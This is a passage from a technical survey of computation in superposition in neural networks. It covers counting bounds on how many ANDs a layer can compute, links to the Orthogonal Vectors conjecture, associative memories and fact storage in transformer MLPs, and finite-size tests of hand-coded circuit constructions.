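The limit on storing features is far higher than the limit on computing with them. By the estimate used earlier for random directions, 10,000 neurons can hold at least 70 billion feature directions with overlaps of at most 0.1. Doubling the width raises the limit on computed ANDs fourfold, to about 80 million, but squares the number of directions, to about 5 × 10²¹. Adler and Shavit describe their result as the first subexponential bound on capacity.

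The same difference appears in tasks that need no nonlinearity. Adler and Shavit prove the same kind of bound for a task called Neural Permutation, in which the network only has to rearrange m stored features into any given order. No feature changes its value, but the network still needs order m·log m bits because there are m! possible orders. The bound doesn't apply to storage because a layer that only holds features in fixed directions doesn't have to implement an arbitrary function from a large set. A step that must be able to send each feature to an arbitrary new place needs enough bits to specify where each one goes. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features, but the next layer can act selectively on only about as many as its weights can specify.

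The feature-channel construction nearly matches this bound, but only when two features are active. The proof uses only inputs with two active features, so the bound doesn't rise with the number of active features, s, while every construction gets wider as s grows. For ten active features, the best width achieved is far above the counting bound, and nobody has shown which is closer to the true minimum.

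The counting bound also can't explain why Hänni and colleagues reach only about n^1.5 gates per level, since it permits almost n² gates whether the values between layers are exact or approximate.

### Why U-AND can be narrower

The bound depends on the number of functions. Specifying one function takes log₂1 = 0 bits, so the bound does not constrain a network built for a single function. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the result as a limit on a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in a specified family.

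This is why the width of Hänni and colleagues' U-AND layer can grow as slowly as a power of log m. If the layer had to output the same ANDs in any specified order, the bound would require its width to grow slightly faster than m.

The readouts hold the information about which AND is which, and the definition of ε-linear representation doesn't count them toward the network's size. But if a network must pass on any chosen list of 10,000 ANDs in superposition, the next matrix must encode that choice, so the minimum of 154 neurons for one 8-bit matrix applies again.

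U-AND has a lower bound of another kind, based on matrix rank. The readouts on all inputs that activate exactly one pair form an m′ × m′ table with values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. Its rank is at most n + 1, because each entry is a weighted sum of n neurons plus a constant. Noga Alon's theorem, which Garg and colleagues used for storage, implies that such a table has rank at least of order log m′ for a fixed error, so n must grow at least in proportion to log m. For fixed s and ε, a random-subset layer with a fixed connection probability matches this growth.

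### Precision, depth and separate input lines

If a network has L square matrices with b bits per weight, the condition is L·b·n² ≥ log₂K. In the example, using 32-bit weights or four matrices of 8-bit weights halves the minimum from 154 neurons per layer to 77. The required number of parameter bits stays the same, so added depth reduces only the number of neurons needed per layer.

The assumption of square matrices matters even more. If the 1,000 inputs arrive on separate lines and each of the 10,000 outputs has its own weighted sum of the hidden neurons, the network has 11,000 weights per hidden neuron, and three hidden neurons would supply enough bits. Counting bits therefore puts almost no constraint on networks in which only the hidden layer is narrow, a case some researchers call compressed computation. A stronger bound for that case would have to use limits on what the neurons can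 compute.

Unlimited precision does not remove the bound, because although a real number can contain any amount of information, only information that affects the outputs counts. A threshold gate can compute 2^Θ(n²) different functions of n yes/no inputs, as noted in *Limits on representing Boolean functions by linear combinations of simple functions* (Williams, 2018), so each of its n weights can hold order n bits that affect the output.

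That count covers all 2ⁿ inputs, whereas Adler and Shavit's proof uses only m′ test inputs. A flat boundary can divide N points in n dimensions in at most about Nⁿ ways, so on m′ inputs each weight contributes at most about log₂m′ bits, however precise it is. Similar counts underlie the bounds on a network's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs it can label in every yes/no pattern by changing its weights. For a ReLU network of fixed depth with a fixed way of reading the outputs, these bounds give a minimum of order m′ weights instead of m′·log m′ bits. Unlimited precision therefore raises the capacity from order n²/log n to at most order n². In very deep networks each weight can contribute more, and some constructions for memorising finite samples use this.

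### Threshold circuits and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture

Counting arguments prove that most functions are hard to compute without identifying a hard one. A network with one hidden layer of threshold gates and a weighted sum as output is a depth-two threshold circuit. Williams notes that the search for an explicit function that needs more than polynomially many gates in such a circuit has been largely unsuccessful, although the question dates from 1994. He proves that for every power k, some problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are quick to check) needs more than d^k gates on d inputs, and that the same holds for ReLU neurons. A strong lower bound for one particular task that a trained network performs would probably be just as difficult to prove.

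More is known about ANDs without the sparsity condition. If m′ gates have separate inputs and any number of inputs can be active, the outputs can form any of 2^m′ patterns. A layer of n neurons with b bits each has only 2^(bn) states, so it needs at least m′/b neurons to represent them all. With 8-bit activations, 10,000 such gates need at least 1,250 neurons in that layer, regardless of the size or design of the rest of the network.

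This simple count fails if activations can have unlimited precision. For that case, Adler and Shavit report, citing a personal communication from Ryan Williams, that a network would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture if it computed m′ ANDs without sparsity using a number of neurons that grows more slowly than m′/log m′.

The Orthogonal Vectors problem is to decide whether any two of N lists of d bits have no 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about N²·d steps. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is that no algorithm does much better once the lists are long enough. Specifically, for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in N^(2−δ) steps when d = c·log N. Kane and Williams, in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture for Branching Programs and Formulas*, list edit distance and longest common subsequence among the problems whose known algorithms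 are close to optimal if the conjecture is true.

Published theorems can be combined into an argument for the conditional result. Suppose the network takes two lists x and y of length d and computes the d gates "xᵢ AND yᵢ" exactly. The lists are orthogonal if the outputs sum to zero.

1. Each of the network's H ReLU neurons is either on or off, which gives at most 2^H patterns. Within one pattern, the sum of the outputs is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
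2. Belonging to a pattern means satisfying H threshold conditions. Kristoffer Hansen and Vladimir Podolskii proved that a threshold condition on d inputs is a sum of polynomially many exact thresholds, which test whether a weighted sum equals a given number. They also proved that an AND of exact thresholds is itself an exact threshold.
3. Multiplying out the H conditions turns the whole orthogonality test into a sum of about 2^(O(H·log d)) exact thresholds.
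4. An exact threshold has the form a·x + b·y = t. To count the pairs of lists that satisfy it, a computer can sort the values of a·x and t − b·y and look for matches, which takes about N·log N steps instead of N².

If H grows more slowly than d/log d, the number of exact thresholds in step 3 grows more slowly than any exponential in d. Williams (2024), in *The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture and Non-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds*, proved that if sums of so few thresholds existed for every d, they would let a computer count all orthogonal pairs in N^(1+δ) steps for any δ > 0. The algorithm in his proof finds a good sum for short lists by brute force and combines copies of it to handle long ones, so the result holds even if the sums are hard to find.

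The result leaves room for savings of up to a factor of about log m′, roughly 20 for a million gates, so "no superposition without sparsity" holds only up to that factor. It also depends on the conjecture, about which Williams himself has doubts. In his computer searches, lists of length up to six never needed more terms than their length. If that pattern continued, the conjecture would be false. This would remove the argument against dense superposition, but would not provide a network that achieves it. However, the conjecture does follow from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm for testing whether logical formulas can be satisfied is much faster than trying every assignment.

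### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. Adler and Shavit claim that their bound puts an explicit limit on how much either method can shrink a model while preserving its expressibility, the range of functions it can compute.

The last condition matters most. A company that distils a language model wants to preserve only the function that training produced, and the bound doesn't limit how far a single function can be compressed. For example, a few lines of code can replace a network that computes the ANDs of inputs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The counting argument shows only that most networks in the family have no such short description. A trained network might also lack one, but showing that would require separate evidence.

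Even for typical members of the family, the limit can be far below a network's actual size. The network with one neuron per AND, stored as a full matrix of ten million 8-bit weights, takes 80 million bits, over 400 times the minimum. Pruning it to its 20,000 nonzero weights and storing a list of their positions removes nearly all of the excess. The limit applies to bits, so a method that halves the number of weights and doubles their precision doesn't necessarily get closer to it. Distillation usually tolerates errors on rare inputs, which are the ones where a sparse AND is true.

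Adler and Shavit suggest how the argument might extend to language models. Training the same architecture on English or on Mandarin text produces very different functions. If any two sufficiently different orderings of a corpus of r words also produced clearly different functions, the architecture would need on the order of r·log r bits of parameters. They don't try to prove the premise, and it can't be true for large corpora. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights has 8 × 10¹² bits, which can distinguish all the orderings of at most about 220 billion words. If it trains on more text than that, many orderings must lead to the same weights.

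Adler and Shavit also conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features a network computes, which goes further than their proofs. The proofs support treating it as an upper limit on how many arbitrarily chosen features a network can compute, and hand-built networks can nearly reach that limit when two features are active. A trained network may compute far fewer features, or far more if "computes" means only that some readout exists, because a random layer makes every pairwise AND readable without storing any information about them.

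## Associative memories and the lookup of facts

Factual knowledge is arbitrary information that a network has to store in its weights. Nothing in the name Michael Jordan implies basketball, so a language model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" must have stored the connection. Researchers studied this kind of storage, called associative memory, decades before they discussed superposition. An associative memory stores a set of patterns and returns a whole pattern when given a cue, which is a partial or damaged copy of that pattern.

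### Hopfield networks

The standard model of associative memory is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. It has n neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and a weight between every pair. *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall* (Kleinfeld, 2005) gives the usual storage rule. Each pattern adds 1/n to the weight between two neurons if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1/n if they differ. To recall a pattern, the network starts from the cue and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of its weighted input.

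Suppose the network stores Q random patterns and its neurons hold one of them. Each neuron's input is then its correct value plus interference from the other patterns, which has a standard deviation of about √(Q/n). A neuron flips wrongly only if the interference exceeds 1 in the wrong direction, which has a probability of roughly e^(−n/(2Q)). Recalling one pattern requires all n neurons to be correct, so this probability must be about 1/n, which gives Q = n/(2·ln n). Recalling every pattern requires nearly n² correct values, so the probability must be about 1/n², which gives Q = n/(4·ln n).

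*The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) establishes that a network of n neurons can store up to n/(2·ln n) patterns if most must be exactly recoverable, and n/(4·ln n) if all must be. For 10,000 neurons, these capacities are 543 and 271 patterns. By the normal approximation, about 91% of patterns are free of errors at 543, and there is about a 0.2% chance of any error in any pattern at 271. The network can also recall patterns from damaged cues. Komlos and Paturi (1988) prove in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model* that, below n/(4·ln n) patterns, it can correct errors in a fixed fraction of the neurons, whichever neurons are wrong.

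### Dense associative memories

A Hopfield network adds up its stored patterns, each weighted by its overlap with the current state. In a network of n neurons, a random pattern's overlap is only about 1/√n, but these small contributions accumulate. Dense associative memories, which Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced in 2016, weight each pattern by a higher power of the overlap. With 10,000 neurons, squaring reduces a typical overlap of 0.01 to 0.0001, while the matching pattern keeps its weight of 1. For Q stored patterns and the power k, the total interference is about √(Q/n^k), so the number of patterns can grow as n^k, up to logarithmic factors. Replacing the power with an exponential function makes the capacity exponential in n.

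The earlier Kanerva memory also has exponential capacity. Chou (1987) shows that its capacity can grow at the highest rate possible for any associative memory. That rate depends on what fraction of the cue's bits may be wrong. If up to 10% may be wrong, the limit is about 2^(0.53n) patterns of n bits.

These capacities count only the neurons that hold the pattern. Storing Q patterns of n bits still takes about Q·n bits of storage. A dense memory needs either one additional unit per pattern, to compute the overlaps, or a separate weight for each combination of k neurons that feeds a given neuron. It stores more patterns per neuron, but its weights still limit the total number of bits it can store.

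### Recalling a fact is an AND

A fact links a subject and a relation to an attribute, as in (Michael Jordan, sport) → basketball. Looking up the attribute requires an AND of the subject and the relation, because the subject alone doesn't determine whether the question is about his sport or his birthplace, and the relation alone applies to every athlete. Identifying the subject takes another AND, of the first and last names, since "Michael" could also refer to Michael Phelps.

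A network can sometimes avoid computing the AND by adding scores. The subject adds 1 to every answer connected with Michael Jordan, and the relation adds 1 to every sport. Basketball scores 2 and everything else at most 1, so the network only has to choose the highest score. But this fails when relations share answers. Suppose Ann comes from Paris and lives in Rome, while Ben comes from Rome and lives in Paris. Let g be the score of Paris minus the score of Rome. If scores simply add, the identity that stopped weighted sums from computing an AND applies again:

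g(Ann, birthplace) + g(Ben, residence) = g(Ann, residence) + g(Ben, birthplace).

The correct answers require the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, so no choice of scores gets all four facts right. The network needs a nonlinear step that combines subject and relation.

Memorisation in language models is probably computation in superposition. GPT-2 can complete sentences about many Michaels, but its vector for the word "Michael" can't contain everything the model has stored about them. Results from sparse autoencoders suggest that the vector represents only about 30 to 100 features at once, so the model must retrieve each fact when the context requires it. Many researchers think this happens in the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of ordinary neurons that process the vector at each word separately. The smallest GPT-2 has about 37,000 MLP neurons and presumably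 stores more facts than that. If each fact takes its own AND, the model computes more ANDs than it has neurons.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has counted GPT-2's facts, and the network might not compute a separate AND for each one. Attempts to reverse-engineer fact lookup in real models test these points more directly.

### How many facts a layer can store

Most language models are transformers, which alternate MLPs with attention layers that move information between words. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyses how many facts each type of layer can hold. In its model, every input has a random key vector and every output has a random value vector, both of dimension d.

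The simplest memory is a d × d matrix that sums the outer products of each fact's value and key vectors. Multiplying the matrix by a key gives the right value, plus every other value weighted by the overlap between its key and the one presented. The model then chooses the output whose vector best matches the result. The right output scores about 1 and the interference on each score is about √Q/d, so the number of facts Q can grow almost as fast as d², the number of weights.

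By a rough estimate, a matrix with d = 1,000 holds about 13,000 facts. A Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons holds only 36 to 72 patterns, because it has to reproduce 1,000 bits per pattern, while choosing one of 13,000 outputs takes only about 14 bits. The matrix's capacity depends on superposition, since it could store only 1,000 facts if the keys were orthogonal. It also depends on different inputs having different outputs, and can fall to about d if they don't.

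An MLP with more hidden neurons can store more facts for the same d. Nichani and colleagues give the n hidden neurons random input weights and choose output weights so that the layer approximates a dense associative memory, which weights each value by a power of the key overlap. The layer stores about n·d facts, up to logarithmic factors, with 2·n·d weights. They trained both kinds of memory until they recalled at least 99% of the associations, and the number of weights needed grew as Q·log Q.

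Nichani and colleagues train a one-layer transformer to produce the attribute for a subject and a relation placed among irrelevant words. Because they assume that different relations never share answers, the attention layer can solve this task alone by adding scores as described above. Alternatively, attention can add the subject and relation vectors, and the MLP can map the sum to the answer. They prove that either method works if the relevant part of the network has about as many parameters as there are facts, up to logarithmic factors, and attention is large enough to pick out the subject and relation. In their experiments, the number of facts stored grew linearly with the total parameter count for a wide range of network shapes.

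Nichani and colleagues prove, for a simplified attention model with many more subjects than relations, that the model first learns to answer from the relation alone, before it uses the AND of subject and relation. At that stage, if asked for the capital of France, it would name a random capital. In an experiment with eight possible answers per relation, the loss stalled at about ln 8, the loss from guessing evenly among the eight, before the model learned to use the subject.

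### Building MLPs that store facts

The logarithmic factors in these proofs can be very large. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) note in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* that the guarantee for the MLP memory of Nichani and colleagues falls short of the optimum by a factor of order log¹¹Q, which is more than a trillion for a million facts. In their own design, an encoder maps each key to a compressed version of its value, and a linear decoder expands it. This compression works for the same reason superposition does. The design uses 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier MLP memory, and its parameter count grows at the same rate as that of trained MLPs.

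A network that can store any set of Q facts, each with M possible answers, needs on the order of Q·log M parameters, by the same counting argument as for ANDs. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reaches this rate for random keys and values with a simpler formula. Each hidden neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the key. The output weights are the sum, over all facts, of each fact's value times the hidden activations for its key. The layer therefore outputs a sum of the stored values, each weighted by approximately the square of the overlap between its key and the input.

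Garcia and colleagues measure reliability by the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. For their design, the margin is at least 1 − C·√(Q·ln Q/(n·d)), where C is a constant. If C were 1, a layer with d = 1,000 and n = 4,000 hidden neurons could hold up to about Q = 300,000 facts, or roughly 80 per neuron. When d grows in proportion to n, the capacity grows as n²/log n, the same rate as the upper limit on computed features.

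An MLP with a positive margin answers correctly when it receives the exact key, but inside a transformer, attention delivers a slightly wrong key. Garcia and colleagues inserted MLPs of increasing width into a separately trained transformer block. The MLPs stored every fact as soon as the margin became positive, but the whole block recalled them reliably only once the margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues also found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP stores and how well a transformer can use it. Capacities measured on exact inputs therefore overstate what a layer can do inside a network.

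These memories process one query at a time. They show that a layer can store many more facts than it has neurons, but not how well the layer would work while dozens of unrelated features are active in the same vector.

### Memorising with very precise weights

These designs need at least about one weight per fact, but a network can use far fewer if each weight can have very many digits. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that a ReLU network can memorise any Q input-output pairs with about √Q neurons and √Q parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The inputs must have a fixed number of dimensions and be at least a minimum distance apart. The network is only 12 neurons wide but about √Q layers deep.

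1. It projects all the inputs onto a line, spaced so that each has a different whole-number part.
2. It divides the line into about √Q blocks. For each block, the weights contain one long number that lists the inputs in binary and another that lists their outputs. The network selects the two numbers for the block that contains its input.
3. It reads the long numbers a few bits at a time, compares each listed input with the actual one, and returns the output for the match.

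For a million pairs, each block holds about 220 pairs and each listed input takes more than 40 bits, so a single weight needs roughly 10,000 bits, compared with 8 to 32 in practice. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with about √Q weights cannot avoid such precision, because memorising Q arbitrary yes/no labels takes about Q bits in total, or about √Q bits per weight. With B bits per weight, for B up to √Q, the network needs about Q/B weights, again up to logarithmic factors.

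Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, show that the network doesn't have to be so narrow. Width times depth can stay near √Q for a range of widths and depths if the spacing between inputs shrinks at most polynomially in Q. If some inputs are exponentially close, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to Q.

The theorem is of little use for computing ANDs. As *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* points out, a memorising network would have to store the right outputs for every admissible input. There are about 41 billion such inputs when four of 1,000 features are active. A layer that computes ANDs avoids this because each AND depends on only two features. Nichani and colleagues add that training can't find the √Q solutions at realistic precision, whereas a single step of gradient descent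 produces their own matrix memory.

### Two networks that recognise names

Neuron counts alone can therefore be misleading, even in very small networks. Suppose a network receives a first name and a last name and must determine whether they belong to the same athlete. There are eight athletes, each name has its own input line, and no two athletes share a name.

One solution uses six neurons. Each athlete's two names share a three-bit code. Each bit has two neurons, one for names with a 1 in that position and one for names with a 0. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it fires only if both names have its bit value. The network outputs "famous" if three neurons fire.

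| Input | Codes of the two names | Neurons that fire | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 101, 101 | 3 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 101, 111 | 2 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 111, 000 | 0 | not famous |

This is computation in superposition, since six neurons recognise eight pairs and each neuron is used for four of them. Recognising Q pairs takes only 2·log₂Q neurons, so twelve are enough for 64 pairs.

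The other solution needs only two neurons for any number of pairs. Each athlete gets a different number, which is used as the weight of the first name and, with a minus sign, as the weight of the last name. If Babe has weight 1, Ruth −1, Peyton 2 and Manning −2, then Peyton Manning adds up to 0, while Peyton Ruth adds up to 1. One neuron detects positive totals and the other detects negative totals, so the pair is famous if neither fires.

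For a million pairs, each name needs a 20-bit number to identify its partner. The designs differ mainly in where they store that number, so the two-neuron network does not store information more efficiently.

| Design | Neurons | Location of each name's 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | 1,000,000 | the choice of which neuron reads the name |
| Matching codes | 40 | 20 weights of one bit each, with their opposites in 20 more |
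| Cancelling numbers | 2 | one 20-bit weight, repeated with the opposite sign in the other neuron |

All three descriptions take about 40 million bits for the two million names, compared with a minimum of about 18.5 million for an arbitrary pairing. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, so with such weights the cancelling network could recognise at most 256 pairs. The network is also sensitive to noise, because totals for wrong pairs can be as small as 1 while the weights range up to a million. In a small trained version, randomly changing each weight by about 10% reduced accuracy, although further training restored it.

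The cancelling network also needs a separate input line for every name. If the names were given in superposition as a vector of length d, each neuron would have only d weights, which generally cannot give all 2Q names their numbers once 2Q exceeds d. The network also fails if several names can be active at once, because the weights of mismatched names can add up to 0, as 1, 4, −2 and −3 do.

Even when the two-neuron method works, it only detects that a pair is famous. Both neurons output 0 for every famous pair, so a later layer can't distinguish Babe Ruth from Michael Jordan or look up either one's sport. With matching codes, a different set of neurons fires for each athlete, which later layers can use to retrieve other facts.

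Training does not reliably produce either design in pure form. A six-neuron network trained on the eight athletes learned a mixture, in which some neurons added evidence for famous pairs and others worked in twos to detect mismatches. A two-neuron network whose activation function lets a little of each negative total through reliably learned the cancelling solution when the last-name weights started out negative. From other starting points, it needed help to find that solution, such as noise from training on small batches of examples.

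## Hand-coded networks tested at finite size

A researcher can test a construction designed on paper by writing its weights into a network and running it. A proof covers every input it specifies and every size above some threshold, but the threshold may be enormous, and the assumptions may not fit any useful circuit. Running the network can reveal both problems. However, it tests only the chosen sizes and inputs, and a failed run doesn't show that a better design is impossible.

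*Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction for packing many circuits into one network. The construction relies on leading-order error estimates, so it especially needed testing at finite size. Linsefors and Bushnaq tested it this way in *Rotations in Superposition*.

### Rotation circuits with an on-indicator

Each of their circuits holds a two-dimensional vector of length 1 and rotates it by a fixed angle at every layer. The angle is random and differs between circuits. Since a plain rotation would pass small false inputs on to the next layer, each circuit also carries an on-indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. If r is a coordinate of the rotated vector, the next layer computes

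ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α = 1, r + 1 is never negative, so the result is r. When α = 0 and r is just small noise, the ReLU's input is about −1, so the result is 0.

Linsefors and Bushnaq also protect the indicator from errors, using two neurons. The difference between their outputs, ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5), removes errors of up to 0.25, as Adler and Shavit's threshold does. A single neuron, ReLU(2α − 1), would copy 0 and 1 correctly but double any error in an active indicator at each layer. The vector takes two more neurons, so a circuit has four.

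The original construction had no biases and required different circuits to have uncorrelated weights, but the rotation circuits need biases and all process their indicators with the same weights. To handle the shared weights, Linsefors and Bushnaq split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's own deviation from that average. They embed the deviations as before and use a separate matrix for the average. This matrix has positive entries wherever some circuit connects two neurons and negative entries elsewhere, balanced so that the interference between circuits averages zero. All circuits must also have the same biases. Rescaling a circuit can usually make them match, but if the biases have different signs, the circuit may need up to twice as many neurons.

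Linsefors and Bushnaq recomputed the indicators at every layer because they wanted to test a general method. For rotations alone, writing the indicators into the network once and copying them forward would be more efficient.

### Predicted and measured errors

The main run had n = 1,000 neurons per layer and T = 557 circuits of width c = 4, with S = 6 copies of each circuit neuron. If every circuit had its own neurons, only 250 circuits would fit. The spacing rule allows at most 557 circuits at this size, although the requirement that two circuits share at most one neuron would alone allow up to 2,075.

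The error is the distance between the vector the readout returns and the correct one. At an error of 1, a circuit does no better than guessing zero. The table compares the typical errors predicted by Linsefors and Bushnaq's formula with the errors they measured for one, two and three active circuits (z).

| Rotation | Predicted error, z = 1 | Predicted error, z = 2 | Predicted error, z = 3 | Average circuit beats guessing | All 557 circuits beat guessing |
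|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.26 | for every z | for z = 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.53 | for every z | for z = 1 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.70 | for every z | never |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.84 | for z = 1 | never |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.96 | never | never |

With one active circuit, the predicted mean squared error after five rotations is about 0.03, but the measured value was at least 1. The predictions were accurate in the first layers, then increasingly underestimated the error as it grew.

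The first row is also easier than it looks, because the network's weights perform only four of the five rotations. The designer performs the first one while preparing the input.

The predicted error rises sharply from one active circuit to two because of the weights that all circuits share. An active circuit's common part has a squared size of 8 at the two vector neurons, compared with 1 for the rotated vector. A second active circuit therefore causes much more interference than the rotations alone would. Linsefors and Bushnaq guessed the formula for this common part rather than deriving it, and checked it on made-up weights. It fitted well for small errors but was off by up to 50% for larger ones.

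The theory fails because it assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that no active circuit is using. An inactive circuit's indicator blocks errors only up to 0.25. With six copies, sharing one neuron with an active circuit raises the indicator's reading by 1/6, which is harmless, but sharing a neuron with each of two active circuits raises it to 1/3, which passes the threshold. By a rough count, when two circuits are active, this happens to eight of the 555 inactive ones already in the first layer. The false signals switch on more neurons, which let through more noise, and so on. Linsefors and Bushnaq call this a seizure, and they saw the fraction of neurons that fired rise above the predicted level.

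More copies would help, since two active circuits can't push a reading above 0.25 if S is at least 8, but the network would then have room for fewer circuits. Error correction layers could remove errors from the indicators, but they could do the same for the vectors only if the designer restricted the angles to a fixed list.

The worst-case results are less certain for two or three active circuits than for one. Linsefors and Bushnaq ran every circuit alone, but for two or three active circuits they tried 55,700 random combinations. For three, that is about 0.2% of the 28.6 million possible. They chose this number because the largest error had nearly stopped changing, but an untested combination could still produce a larger one.

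### How wide a network must be

In a later comment, one of the two researchers wrote that the theory works when T(c/n)² is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks that fit on a laptop. Rearranged, the condition is

T < 0.004·(n/c)².

This limit allows more circuits than the n/c that fit with dedicated neurons only if 0.004·(n/c) exceeds 1, so n/c must be above 250. The main run had n/c = 250, exactly at that threshold, and its 557 circuits gave a value of 0.009, more than twice the limit of 0.004. The run therefore tested the construction outside its working range, which explains much of the disagreement in the table.

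Larger networks would do better. An MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons. With circuits of width 4, the condition allows about 2,360 circuits, three times as many as with dedicated neurons. With circuits of width 10, it allows about 380, compared with 307 with dedicated neurons. At 10,000 neurons and width 4, it would allow ten times as many circuits as with dedicated neurons.

These figures are rough because the comment gives neither the depth nor the number of active circuits, and 0.004 was read from plots rather than derived. The worst-case condition also contains a factor of log T, so the limit should tighten slowly as networks grow. If 0.004 is correct at the break-even point, the logarithm reduces the tenfold gain to about sixfold. Even so, these figures are much more informative than the asymptotic estimate that about n²/c² circuits fit, which would suggest 62,500 circuits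 for 1,000 neurons and width 4.

### Passing one circuit between blocks

In *Ping pong computation in superposition*, Alex Gibson designed the error-free scheme for a single active circuit. He divides the n neurons into n/c blocks of c neurons and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks (i, j), so the network can fit (n/c)² circuits.

The input contains the circuit's c starting values and the labels of its two blocks. The network then works as follows.

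1. It loads the values into block i.
2. The label of j adds a large negative bias to every block except j, so all the others output 0 in the next layer.
3. Block j receives the values from block i through a c × c weight matrix that belongs to this circuit alone. The label of i supplies the circuit's biases. Block j now holds exactly what the small circuit would have computed.
4. The roles reverse, and the values return from j to i through the next layer's weights.

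Loading and unloading take two extra layers. Many circuits can use the same block, but each pair of blocks has its own weights, so no two circuits use the same weight in the same layer.

At first each label needs one neuron per block. The label of the block only has to silence the other blocks, so Gibson saves neurons by writing it as a binary number. Every bit that differs from a block's own number adds a large penalty to that block. The other label has to stay in its longer form because it must supply a separate set of biases for each circuit.

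Gibson tested a version without the binary labels. It held 16,384 randomly chosen circuits of width 8 in a layer of 1,024 neurons plus 256 for the labels. If each circuit had its own neurons, the same 1,280 neurons would hold 160 circuits. He ran only one layer, which is enough to check the method because the output has the same format as the input. Binary labels would reduce the width from 1,280 to 1,159. The circuits' own weights and biases would then make up about 88% of the network's parameters per layer, so by a simple parameter count hardly any more circuits could fit.

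The algebra already guarantees the result at every size, so the run mainly tests whether the code matches it. The weakness is that only one circuit can be active. If a second circuit runs from block k to block l, block j receives full-strength values from both i and k. Gibson notes that the construction doesn't directly extend to this case.

### Rare failures instead of small errors

Gibson argues for avoiding noise between layers because neural networks tend to have very large Lipschitz constants. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a small change in its input, so an error that looks negligible in one layer can require a large constant in the final bound, and these constants are hard to calculate. He prefers designs that are exactly right with high probability and fail completely otherwise. The rotations experiment supports his concern, since noise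 grew rapidly there even though no active circuit amplified its own errors.

*Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* applies the idea to several active features. Each feature gets a random set of neurons, and the sets of all active features are switched on. One ReLU per neuron reduces every positive value to the same level, so it no longer matters how strongly a neuron was on or how many features share it. The network then marks a feature as active if all its neurons are on. It never misses an active feature, and it marks an inactive feature as active only if the active features' sets together cover that feature's entire set.

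The standard analysis of Bloom filters, the data structure that this design imitates, shows that about 380 neurons keep the chance of any false report at 1% for a million features with ten active. About 140 more neurons reduce it to one in 100,000. A false report adds a wrong feature but leaves the correct ones in place. The design recovers a stored set but does not compute new features from it. Whether a deep network could run many circuits this way is still open.

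### Hiding the circuit in the input

One commenter on Gibson's ping-pong design pointed out a loophole in the task. The designer chooses how to encode each circuit's input, so the encoding could include the circuit's weights. The network would then need only one general-purpose emulator to read and apply the weights, and the number of circuits would hardly matter. The commenter considered this silly as a model of real networks, which have to store those weights.

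The rotations task is especially vulnerable to this trick because a single angle specifies a circuit at every layer. Neither hand-coded network exploits the loophole in this way. Gibson's input only identifies which of the 16,384 circuits to run. That takes 14 bits, whereas a circuit of width 8 has 72 weights and biases per layer.

Another commenter replied that the objection was a good argument against the set-up. Requiring circuits to be very deep relative to the network's width would help, but the commenter called this a hacky fix. It works because an input of 1,159 numbers can hold the parameters of only about 16 such layers at the same precision. The first commenter proposed a cleaner rule, which would fix the input format to contain only the circuit's values and a short code identifying the circuit.

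### Hand-coded and trained weights

Hand-coded networks usually perform worse than trained networks of the same size, even when their capacity grows at the same rate. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), a summary of the fact-storing design by Garcia and colleagues, reports that trained MLPs need 6 to 10 times fewer parameters to store the same facts. Linsefors and Bushnaq found a similar gap in 2026 when they wrote weights for small networks that memorise random sequences. At a required accuracy of 90%, their networks held about a tenth as many facts as trained ones. When they wrote only the input weights and trained the rest, the networks still held 3.5 times fewer facts than fully trained ones.

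The break-even ratio of 250 therefore applies to one construction. A trained network might benefit from sharing neurons at smaller widths, for example by using structure that independent random rotations don't have.

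## Networks trained to compute many ANDs

In the constructions so far, the weights are either chosen by a designer or drawn at random, with a proof that the random draw will probably work. Most networks instead learn their weights by gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce an error measure called the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that none of the constructions guarantees that gradient descent will find its weights. Small networks do learn to share neurons between computations, but what they learn depends on the task and usually differs from the sparse designs in the proofs.

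### Absolute values

The earliest trained example is the absolute-value network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network whose inputs don't share neurons needs two neurons per input. Elhage and colleagues set each input to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drew it uniformly between −1 and 1. A network with three inputs and six neurons learned exactly this solution, with one neuron for each sign of each input.

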